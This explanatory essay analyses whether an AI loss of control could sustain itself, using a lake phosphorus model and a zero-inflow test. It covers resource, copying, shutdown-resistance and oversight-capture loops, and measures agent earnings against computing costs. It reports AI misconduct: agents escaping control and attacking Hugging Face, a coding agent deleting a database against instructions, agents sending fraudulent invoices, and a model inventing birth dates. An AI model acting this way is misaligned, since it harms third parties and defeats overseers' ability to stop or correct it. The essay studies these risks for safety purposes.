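# Feedbacks that could make an AI loss of control self-sustaining

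## What it means for a loss of control to sustain itself

In AI safety, a loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems act outside anyone's effective control, and regaining control is difficult or impossible. Most work on the subject is about preventing this. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that very little of the work deals with what happens afterwards.

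A loss of control over an AI system is self-sustaining if it continues after its original cause has been removed. That cause might be a badly chosen goal, for example, or a permission that nobody should have granted. Some polluted lakes similarly stay murky after the pollution stops because their sediment keeps releasing phosphorus. Removing the cause and waiting is enough only if the loss of control would then fade. If it is self-sustaining, that response fails, possibly without anyone noticing for a while.

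### How the definitions treat recovery

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, defines it as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition doesn't mention recovery, so an incident would still count if an operator regained control within an hour.

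The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, sets a stricter standard. In its loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous year's edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) noted that this left it unclear whether a scenario would count if recovery was very hard but possible. The 2026 wording includes such scenarios.

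The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, which covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Stix and colleagues observe that this arguably includes events that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

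The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as a situation in which the operator can no longer constrain unwanted outcomes or "revert the system to a previous safe state", as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). At the top of the warning scale in the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work.

If "loss of control" means an irreversible loss, then every loss of control lasts by definition, whatever the AI system is like. A definition that requires only that regaining control be "costly or impossible" leaves open whether the loss would last.

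Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a developer may be unable to steer an agent that the company owning the machines can still switch off. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developer's point of view and would count this as a loss of control, but under a definition that requires the agent to be outside anyone's control, it is a near miss.

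### Three claims that people run together

People often conflate three claims about the risk, each of which needs its own evidence: that humans can lose control of an AI system, that the loss can last, and that nobody can reverse it.

Control can be lost without any special mechanism. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that their severe scenarios would require: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. These factors mainly concern how a loss of control starts. In a looser sense of the term, one has already started. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that agents OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

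The claim that a loss of control can last is stronger than the claim that one can happen, and it needs an explanation. Sometimes the loss lasts because its cause is still present. If a company keeps starting new runs of a faulty agent, for example, the faults recur until the company stops. New runs, paid computing and credentials are external input, meaning whatever people keep supplying to the process. A loss of control can outlast that input only if something inside the process keeps renewing the loss.

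A loss of control sustains itself through a self-reinforcing feedback, or loop, in which more of something leads to still more of it. Whether the loop can keep going depends on its gain, which is how much one round returns for each unit put in. If an agent spends ten dollars on computing and earns twelve, the gain is 1.2 and the next round can be larger. If it earns only eight, the gain is 0.8. The agent still earns money but can't keep itself going, because it has ten dollars to spend in the first round, then eight, then 6.40, and so on down to nothing.

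For the loss to be irreversible, the loop would have to overcome everything that people are able and willing to do against it. A restoring force is anything that pushes the system back towards human control, such as detection, takedown or loss of funds. Gruetzemacher separates scenarios in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible", because the first kind calls for a response plan and the second can only be prevented. He also argues that hardening infrastructure can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". If so, irreversibility depends on both the AI system and the defences, and it can change when the defences do. In an intermediate case, called hysteresis, people can undo the change, but only by pushing the cause back past the point at which the change happened.

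Irreversible damage, such as deleted data, is different from a self-sustaining loss of control because it lasts without a feedback loop. Stix and colleagues handle this distinction well in theory by separating severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) from persistence. They split persistence into the difficulty of stopping the AI system from doing further harm and the difficulty of interrupting the harmful process it has set off.

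Their data are less helpful, because they used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. They extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for such an estimate. Their chart therefore cannot show the cases that are interesting for studying self-sustaining states, such as a loss of control that does modest harm but never fully ends, or one that does severe harm but ends within a day.

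Removing the first cause also requires that there be one. The accounts of loss of control that Barrett and colleagues describe range from the sudden breakout of a powerful system to a slow build-up of dependence on AI. In some, vulnerabilities accumulate until a trigger sets off the loss of control. Removing that trigger would leave the vulnerabilities in place. The Institute for Security and Technology expects gradual loss of control to be more likely, and the cause would then be harder to identify and remove.

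### What an agent needs in order to keep running

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An agent is a model running with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take actions over many steps.

An agent needs more than its weights to keep running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the supporting software in which the code runs), all working on another machine. The agent also needs electricity, accounts and permissions to reach anything beyond its own machine, and someone to pay the bill. Each of these needs is a point where a feedback loop could form and where people could break it.

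| Need | Usual supplier | How people can cut it | Loop that could renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or a public download | Delete every copy within reach | Copying |
| Hardware | The developer or a cloud company | Switch off or reclaim the machines | Resources, copying |
| Electricity | The data centre's operator | Cut power to the site | Resources, since rented machines come with power |
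| Software | The developer or open-source projects | Remove or disable the program | Copying |
| Access rights | The operator and outside services | Revoke them | Resistance to shutdown, capture of oversight |
| Money, or a host who pays | The operator | Freeze the funds, or persuade the host to stop | Resources |

While there is only one copy of an agent, the people trying to stop it have an advantage, because the agent needs all six items on the list and they need to take away only one. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how that advantage could shrink in stages. Ordinary agents depend on a human sponsor for accounts, computing and payment, and the sponsor can easily end one by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. An agent that covered its own costs would no longer need the sponsor, but it would still depend on a particular host, which could shut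 it down however much money it had. Copies on several hosts would remove that weak point. At the last stage, the agent would also adapt when platforms changed their rules. The paper presents this as a near-term possibility, but the stages are most useful for showing when each way of stopping an agent would no longer work.

An interruption can also be temporary without anyone intending it. If a data centre loses power, the files on its disks survive, and the agent may run again when the power returns. Stored residue is anything left over from an earlier episode that can restart it, such as files, access rights, copies of weights, or habits that training has put into a model. Gruetzemacher builds his response plan around this problem. In what he calls an accidental loss of control, such as automated systems competing for resources faster than people can intervene, the trouble ends once someone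 disconnects the systems from each other. In an adversarial one, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, dormant copies might survive containment and start again when people relax it. This argument rests on how such systems could behave, and no actual cases support it yet, but it is a good reason to check separately whether an episode has stopped and whether it could restart.

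A loss of control could sustain itself even if AI systems still needed people. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra described a much stricter condition, in which a population of AI systems has its own chips, power supply and robots, and could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years, but also pointed out that AI systems might hold robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

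A loss of control could sustain itself through people. If a cloud company rents machines to an agent because the agent pays its bills, the company is part of the resource loop, even if nobody there knows who the customer is. A laboratory that runs the same agent for an experiment is instead supplying external input, which it can stop. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests asking how many people a population of AI systems would need, and how expert they would have to be. That is probably the better question for policy, since those people could refuse.

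### Four candidate loops and an order for assessing them

In the resource loop, an agent's work brings in money or computing power, which gives it more running time to bring in more. In the copying loop, working copies of a system make further copies, and their number grows if each makes, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. Resistance to shutdown would be a loop if surviving one attempt left a system better placed to survive the next. Otherwise it is an obstacle that delays people but does not grow.

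Capture of oversight would sustain a loss of control by weakening the means of correcting it. Chin and colleagues describe control as a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. An oversight channel is any route by which people do the sensing (logs, monitors and tests) or the intervening (retraining and regulation). If AI systems come to run those channels, a fault in the systems can weaken the channel that would have revealed it, which allows further faults. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that automating AI research could reduce effective human oversight, make accidents and misalignment harder to identify, and compromise the AI supply chain in ways that are hard to notice and hard to reverse.

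According to a standard theoretical argument, a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any objective. Uuk and colleagues organise their review of the evidence around this argument. It can't be used to calculate the gain of any loop, however, because it concerns only tendencies, and an agent with a strong tendency to seek money may still be bad at earning it.

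Capture of oversight does not require AI systems that tend to resist people. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control by their own behaviour, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control.

Someone assessing the risk can first estimate each loop's gain separately, assuming the external input has stopped. They then look for stored residue, because a loop with a gain below 1 can die out and still leave behind the means to start again. Finally, they subtract the restoring forces, taking timing into account. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

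The loops can be considered together only after that. One loop can feed another, as when an AI's earnings pay for the machines that run its new copies, and two loops that would each fade alone might persist together. Published threat assessments are best left for a final comparison, since most of them measure something narrower. For example, Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for eight properties of AI systems, including self-preservation and autonomous replication, but do not model how the properties would act together.

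## The lake model and the test it supplies

Phosphorus, a nutrient, reaches lakes mainly in sewage and in run-off from fertilised land. It feeds algae, and enough algae turn the water murky. Ecologists have studied this process for decades and have reduced the feedback that keeps lakes murky to a single equation. The same equation provides a test for proposed feedbacks in AI systems.

### How sediment keeps a lake murky

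Algae take up phosphorus, die and sink, so much of the phosphorus ends up in the mud at the bottom. Iron compounds in the mud bind it as long as the water above contains oxygen. But rotting algae use up oxygen, and in summer the warm top layer of a deep lake cuts the cold bottom layer off from the air. When the bottom water runs out of oxygen, the iron compounds dissolve and release their phosphorus. Some of it reaches the surface and feeds more algae. These sink and rot, and the bottom water runs out of oxygen sooner the next summer.

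Lewis, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Anoxia begets anoxia*, checked every link of this loop in data from 656 lakes, with a median of 30 years of records per lake. They found support for every link, though the one from algae to oxygen use was weaker than the rest. Phosphorus in the bottom water responded much more strongly once oxygen there averaged less than about 1.8 milligrams per litre. Of the 356 lakes they could check, 34% had fallen below that level. But they had no usable records of phosphorus flowing into the lakes, so their results can't show how long the loop would keep a lake murky after the pollution stopped.

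Lakes can take a decade or more to recover after phosphorus inflows are cut. A new treatment plant cut the phosphorus reaching Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80% in 1973, but according to Meyers, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, the lake's oxygen-free conditions had still not reversed by 1981 because the sediment kept supplying phosphorus. Jeppesen (2005) compared 35 lakes after similar cuts. In most of them, phosphorus in the water took 10 to 15 years to settle at a new level. How quickly water passed through a lake made little difference, which suggests that the sediment, not slow flushing, caused the delay. In a study by Paul Hanson, described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024), most improvements in water quality lagged behind the cuts in phosphorus for the first 40 to 50 years.

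Continued inflow of phosphorus, as well as recycling, can delay a lake's recovery. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* reports research by the ecologist Stephen Carpenter, who attributes much of the delay to soil. Land that has absorbed decades of fertiliser keeps losing phosphorus to the lake long after farmers stop adding more. Someone watching only the lake could not tell this inflow from recycling.

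Cutting nutrient inflow remains the standard cure for murky lakes. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, concluded from whole-lake experiments and case histories that it is the only method with proven success. That success would be hard to explain if most murky lakes could stay murky with no inflow.

### The equation

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, sorted murky lakes by how they respond when inflow falls. Some recover at once and in proportion to the cut. Some need an extreme cut that lasts for a while, and others can't recover through cuts alone. One equation can produce all of this behaviour. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write it in a simplified form:

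dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and its algae, and dx/dt is its rate of change. Phosphorus flows in at rate a and is lost through settling and outflow at rate b times x. The last term is recycling from the sediment. It is tiny when x is small (0.01 at x = 0.1), reaches 0.5 at x = 1, and then levels off towards 1. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey of this literature, links the levelling off to saturation of the sediment. Since the maximum rate of recycling is 1 in these units, a small b means losses are weak compared with recycling.

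In a lake with b = 0.55, as the inflow a rises slowly from zero, phosphorus x increases gradually until a reaches about 0.083 and x about 0.34. Past that point recycling grows faster than losses, and x climbs to about 1.28 with almost no further increase in inflow, turning the lake murky. Bringing the inflow back to 0.08 then does very little. The water clears only when a falls below about 0.047, a little over half the level at which it turned murky. Between those two levels, the lake's state depends on its history. With a at 0.06, x settles at about 0.15 if the lake was clear beforehand and at about 1.12 if it was murky. This is hysteresis, and here it is reversible because a large enough cut in inflow clears the lake.

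With b = 0.45, a murky lake can stay murky even with no inflow, because recycling and losses balance at about 0.72 when x is about 1.6. Cutting inflow alone will therefore never clear this lake. Mäler and colleagues note that people would have to change b, for instance by releasing fish that alter the lake's animal life. In the equation, a one-off removal of phosphorus would also clear the lake if it brought x below about 0.63.

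When b is above about 0.65 (exactly 3√3/8), there is no hysteresis, but the feedback can still be strong. With b = 0.7 and x near 0.58, a small rise in inflow raises phosphorus about 14 times as much as it would without recycling, but phosphorus returns along the same path when inflow falls again. For this reason, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) warn in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* that finding a positive feedback does not prove that a system has two stable states. For the lake to have two, there must be a range of phosphorus levels over which recycling rises faster than losses.

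The border between reversible and irreversible cases lies at b = 0.5, where the peak gain with no inflow is 1. This gain is recycling divided by losses, or x/(b(1 + x²)), and it peaks at 1/(2b) when x = 1. For b = 0.55 the peak is 0.91, so phosphorus declines from any level. For b = 0.45 the peak is 1.11, and the gain is above 1 when x is between 0.63 and 1.6. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* uses the lower of the two points where the gain equals 1, calculated with no inflow, to define when a lake has become irreversibly murky.

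Slow recovery is weak evidence of a self-sustaining state. With b = 0.55 and no inflow, x takes about six times as long to fall from 1.28 to 0.3 as it would without recycling, even though the lake is clearing the whole time.

*Time scale of resilience loss* uses a more detailed model that treats the phosphorus in the water and the sediment as separate stocks. In this model, even the irreversible case eventually ends if inflow stops, because recycling only moves phosphorus from one stock to the other, while outflow and burial remove it for good. But burial removes only 0.1% of the sediment's phosphorus a year. At the model's rates, a lake whose sediment holds twice the phosphorus needed to keep the water murky would stay murky for more than 150 years, which is effectively permanent for anyone living beside it.

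### Do real lakes behave like this?

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands seems to show hysteresis. Its underwater plants, which help keep the water clear, collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. Scheffer and colleagues show that the plants returned only in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

Newer work casts doubt on how common such cases are. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) searched for two distinct states in data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and found no sign of them. In the 99 lakes with enough data, nutrients explained about 71% of the variation in algae in single years and 84% in five-year averages. If lakes had two states, averaging should not have improved the prediction, because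 the relationship between nutrients and algae would still differ between clear and murky lakes.

This is strong evidence that shallow lakes do not normally have two stable states. It is weaker evidence against two stable states in individual lakes, because in the team's simulations, data with occasional unstable flips looked much like data with no alternative states. Every lake had a mean depth of less than 3 metres, so the result has little bearing on the oxygen loop in deep lakes.

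Davidson and colleagues do accept that lakes respond late. They cite delays of 10 to 15 years in fish and underwater plants, and list phosphorus left in the sediment among the possible causes. They also disagree with Scheffer and colleagues about biomanipulation, the removal of much of a lake's fish. Scheffer and colleagues reported that a temporary removal could bring back permanently clear water if nutrient levels were not too high. In the longer records that Davidson and colleagues cite, lakes that still received plenty of nutrients gradually became murky again within 5 to 10 years.

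Lakes are therefore a well-supported example of long delay but a more doubtful one of a permanent trap. Anyone applying the idea to AI needs separate evidence of hysteresis, rather than assuming that feedback normally produces it.

### The zero-inflow test

To apply the equation to a proposed AI feedback, an assessor first identifies the stock, inflow, recycling and losses. The stock is whatever would have to persist for the loss of control to persist. Inflow is what enters the stock from outside, recycling is what the stock adds to itself, and losses are whatever removes it. The assessor then sets the inflow to zero and works out whether the stock fades, and how quickly.

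| Loop | Stock | External input | Recycling | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Money and computing that an agent controls | Funding from a sponsor | Earnings from the agent's work | Bills, seizures |
| Copying | Working copies | Copies that people start | Copies that other copies start | Deletion, breakdowns |
| Resistance to shutdown | Access and backups that help a system survive | Permissions that people grant | Further access gained by surviving an attempt | Revocation, clean-up |
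| Capture of oversight | Undetected faults | Faults from new training or poor design | Faults that get past weakened checks | Faults that people find and fix |

Inflow can be hard to tell from recycling, but the equation suggests a rule. Since a does not depend on x, a flow is inflow if it would continue with the stock at zero. A fixed grant is therefore inflow, while customers' payments to an agent are recycling, since they stop when the agent stops. If a company raises its budget for agents every time they do well, the increase is also recycling, even though people approve it.

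The result can depend on the size of the stock when the input stops. With b = 0.45, a lake at x = 0.5 clears once inflow ends, while a lake at x = 0.8 gets murkier. Similarly, a laboratory trial with one or two copies of an agent could miss a loop that sustains itself only at a larger scale. In the copying loop, this would mean the reproduction number rises with the number of copies.

Systems with reversible hysteresis and systems with none both recover when the input is cut to zero. To tell them apart, an assessor has to ask what happens if people only return the input to a level that used to be safe. This question may matter more for AI than the zero-input case, because a company that relies on agents for its daily work is unlikely to switch them all off for long. If its situation resembled the lake with b = 0.55, the company would have to cut its use of agents by more than 40% from the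 point where control was lost to regain control, and a cautious 10% cut would achieve almost nothing.

A lake with clear water can still hold plenty of phosphorus in its mud, so the test doesn't replace the separate check for stored residue.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Cutting a lake's inflow doesn't change b or the recycling curve, because sediment does not plan. A capable agent that noticed its funding had stopped might look for other income or move to machines that nobody was watching, and the cut itself would then raise recycling or lower losses. The test can allow for this if the assessor uses the recycling rate the agent could reach if it tried, instead of the rate before the cut. The achievable rate is harder to estimate, and measurements of well-behaved agents may be of little help.

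People adapt too. After an incident they patch systems, share warnings and change the rules, which increases losses from the stock. They may also grow used to an AI system and check it less, which reduces those losses. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) addresses a version of this problem in ecology by simulating a polluted lake together with the society around it. For AI, a practical answer is to run the test twice, once with the defences that exist today and once with those that people could realistically put in place before the stock grew much larger. If the stock persists in the first case and fades in the second, the outcome depends on how fast people respond.

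A bigger difficulty is that the model's recycling term levels off. Recycling from lake sediment saturates, but copying a file does not use the file up. If every copy made new copies at a steady pace, recycling would be proportional to the stock, at a rate r, and there would be no hysteresis. The stock would fade once the input stopped if r were below b, and would grow from any starting size if r were above b.

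If recycling grows as x², because larger groups of agents earn or copy more per member, the model has no stable murky state. With no input, a stock below b shrinks to zero and a stock above b keeps growing faster. The outcome therefore depends on whether people cut the input before the stock passes b. Real growth would eventually slow because machines, customers and money are finite, but perhaps only at a level far beyond what people could tolerate.

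The lake's numbers therefore don't apply to AI, and we can't assume that a failed system will settle at a stable level or pass through a stage of reversible hysteresis. The comparison between recycling and losses at zero input still applies to all of these curves, and under any of them a real feedback loop may be too weak to sustain anything.

### Hysteresis models of AI systems

Several papers from 2026 apply ideas of this kind to AI, mostly without data. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that organisations send more and more decisions to whichever system is most efficient, and that each decision it handles makes it a better fit for the next. This is a real feedback and resembles the capture of oversight, but the paper contains only definitions and propositions, with no estimate of its strength. Its main theorem is that humans keep control if AI systems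 have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources and little ability to expand their own powers. Those conditions come close to assuming the conclusion. The paper also uses "irreversible" to describe single decisions that would be very hard to reverse, whereas in the lake model it describes a state that persists without inflow.

Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, asks whether a system's permitted steps could ever lead to an unacceptable state. The answer would not show whether that state lasts, because a system that easily reaches a bad state could also easily leave it. Basir illustrates the method with examples such as traffic management, not with measurements of deployed AI systems.

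*First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) is the closest match to the lake model. It models an AI pipeline that has to check its outputs before anything else acts on them. When the pipeline is overloaded, unchecked outputs slip through and create more work. The backlog corresponds to the lake's stock, new tasks to the inflow, work caused by unchecked outputs to the recycling, and completed checks to the losses. The results also resemble the lake's. If unchecked outputs cause little extra work, there is no hysteresis. If they cause more, the pipeline recovers only after its load has dropped well below the point of collapse. If later steps use each unchecked output at least once on average, reducing the load does not help, and people have to reset the pipeline or block unchecked outputs.

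Van Rooyen has some data from simulations and from an experiment on a working pipeline with real processing times and deadlines. The pipeline collapsed and recovered much as the equations predicted. But van Rooyen built the feedback into the experiment, so the results can't show whether AI systems in everyday use have such a feedback, or how strong it would be. Van Rooyen acknowledges that measurements on large production systems are still missing.

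Ordinary computing provides better evidence that software can get stuck in this way. Engineers have documented "metastable failures", in which a large distributed system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone, for example because users' programs keep resending failed requests. Those systems had no goals and did not resist repair, though, and engineers could still reset them or turn away part of the traffic.

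## Testing the resource loop: can the system pay for its own computing?

In the resource loop, an agent's work brings in money, or access to a substitute such as unused cloud credit, and the agent uses this to get more server time. Once people stop funding the agent, it can keep going only if the gain is at least 1.

Before AI agents existed, people argued that they would try to pay for their own computing, but most of the useful evidence on whether they could succeed dates from 2025 and 2026.

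### Why an agent might seek resources

The argument that resources help with almost any goal goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro expected advanced AI systems of almost any design to acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists resource acquisition among the aims that systems with very different final goals would share. For example, more servers could help both a system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes.

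Suppose an agent has to choose between a path that leads to one outcome and a path that leads to three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the second path leads to its favourite three times out of four. Money, like the second path, tends to put more outcomes within reach.

J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagining agents with random desires. Gallow found biases towards choices that leave more options open later, towards leaving less to chance, and towards keeping one's present desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Acquiring resources has drawbacks, and it can close off options as well as open them. For example, an agent with an hour to fix a bug has little use for a second server, and is better off without one if taking it might get the agent switched off.

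This criticism weakens the claim that almost any AI system would seek resources. It applies less to a system with an open-ended, long-term goal, and the goals of real systems aren't random, because training and instructions shape them. The loop also doesn't require an agent to seek resources on its own, since a person can tell it to earn money and spend it on computing. In nearly all the tests below, people told the agents what to pursue, so the results are evidence about ability and only weak evidence about motive.

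### The gain formula and current prices

For money and computing, the gain of the loop is:

gain = (earnings per server-hour × share kept) ÷ price of a server-hour

Earnings here are revenue minus advertising, supplies and all other costs except computing. They include the work of every agent running on the server, and the average must include idle hours. The share kept is the fraction of earnings left after refunds, freezes and seizures.

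Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent earns $30 per server-hour and pays $20 for the server. If it loses 40% of its earnings to freezes and seizures, it keeps $18, so the gain is 0.9 and the loop shrinks. An agent that started with enough money for 100 server-hours could afford about 35 after ten rounds. If it loses only 20%, it keeps $24, so the gain is 1.2 and the loop grows. The same agent could then afford about 620 server-hours after ten rounds. It breaks even if it loses one third of its earnings.

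The $20 is close to what a suitable server costs per hour. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that each chip rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Eight chips cost between $22 and $28 an hour at these rates. Running them continuously for a month costs about $15,800 at the lower rate.

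Newer chips cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, or about $76 an hour for a server with eight of them. These servers also do more work per hour, so the higher rent doesn't necessarily mean a lower gain.

An agent could avoid renting a server by buying tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for use of their models. It would then pay only for what it used, but it could use only the models on offer, and the seller could cut it off at any time.

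### What agents have earned in business

AI agents do well at running simulated businesses. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in commercial roles, tests this with *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating prices and dealing with late deliveries and refunds. The best model on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515.

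That balance leaves out the cost of computing, but the best agents in the simulation could probably still pay for themselves. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Even at 100 million, output would have to cost about $150 per million tokens to use up the profit, and most models cost far less. This estimate leaves out the charge for input.

Real customers have been much harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each devised and ran five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and the agents ran them without human help. In 77 hours, the 15 businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs.

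These businesses lost money even before paying for computing, so their gain was below zero. At the average rate of loss, $1,000 would have lasted about two and a half weeks.

Of the three models, GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it spent little and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising, and only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. At that rate, with the same spending, Fable's five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, nearly breaking even before paying for computing. A fairly modest improvement in salesmanship could therefore matter a lot.

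The test was also short, and few human businesses make a profit in their first three days. But Andon Labs' longer trials haven't gone much better. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents running real businesses had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help. In a later experiment, an agent based on Google's Gemini managed a café in Stockholm, with people doing the physical work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in roughly its first month the café took in $5,700 and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that went on set-up costs, but the agent had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees.

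Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages in the 15 businesses, which might have held the agents back. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with no such ban. Seven agents each received $300 in a bank account, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 of computing, or roughly $5.60 per agent per hour.

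Two of the agents invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped those agents and cancelled the invoices. Slightly more than a quarter of that sum, if paid and kept, would have covered the costs of all seven agents. Fraud could therefore push the gain above 1 where honest selling does not. But it also draws attention quickly. Email providers blocked the agents, recipients complained, and one recipient started a public discussion about the spam.

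People chose the goal in this test, but the agents came up with the invoices themselves. Otherwise, they showed little interest in making money. Almost all of them spent most of the 72 hours in a sleep mode they could have left, one for more than 40 hours without a break. An earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, gave one agent an existing phone app with 61 users. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment had cost $447.

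An agent could also sell its labour rather than run a business. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Customers buy plenty of work below that standard, so an agent might still find paid work, though probably at a lower wage.

Running an independent business also requires an identity, and the models' trained habits made this harder. Faisal reports that Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, and that Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date. In all of these tests, people supplied the bank accounts, which an agent acting alone would have to obtain itself.

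### What agents could take through software flaws

The largest sums in this literature come from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Anyone who finds a flaw in one may be able to take the money directly, so researchers can measure an agent's skill by how much it could take. They run these tests on simulated copies of the blockchain, so nobody loses money.

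Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take $35 million from 12 contracts. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4, a model that anyone can download, reached $44.7 million in what the paper calls "realized profit". Both figures are gross takings from contracts that researchers selected because they had flaws. An agent working alone would first have to find such contracts among many sound ones and pay for the search.

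Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project connected with Anthropic, measured the cost of searching for flaws by running agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 in simulation, and the whole search cost $3,476 in computing. The takings were 1.06 times the cost, an average profit of $109 per flaw. Losing 6% of the takings would have wiped out the profit.

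Even that gain required the agent to take the money before anyone else did. An attacker used one of the two flaws four days after the agent had found it, and someone else rescued the money exposed by the other. If the agent had profited from only the larger flaw, worth about $2,500, the gain would have been 0.72. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the same two flaws. Running two GPT-5 agents instead of one might therefore have doubled the cost without increasing revenue, which would have cut the gain to about 0.53.

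| Test | Earnings before computing | Cost of computing | Gain if the agent keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine, best model (simulated) | $15,015 | 60–100 million output tokens, plus input | Probably above 1 |
| Contract search by GPT-5 (simulated) | $3,694 | $3,476 | 1.06 |
| Seven agents, 72 hours (real) | −$360 | About $2,800 | Below 0 |
| Fifteen businesses, 77 hours (real) | −$2,742 | Not published | Below 0 |

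Both gains above 1 come from simulations, but such gains may also become possible outside them because costs are falling quickly. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the same spending on computing bought about 3.4 times as many successful attacks as it had six months earlier. If nothing else changed, this would raise the gain of the contract search from 1.06 to about 3.6. But rival attackers and the contracts' owners get the same cheaper tools, and an attacker can profit from each flaw only once.

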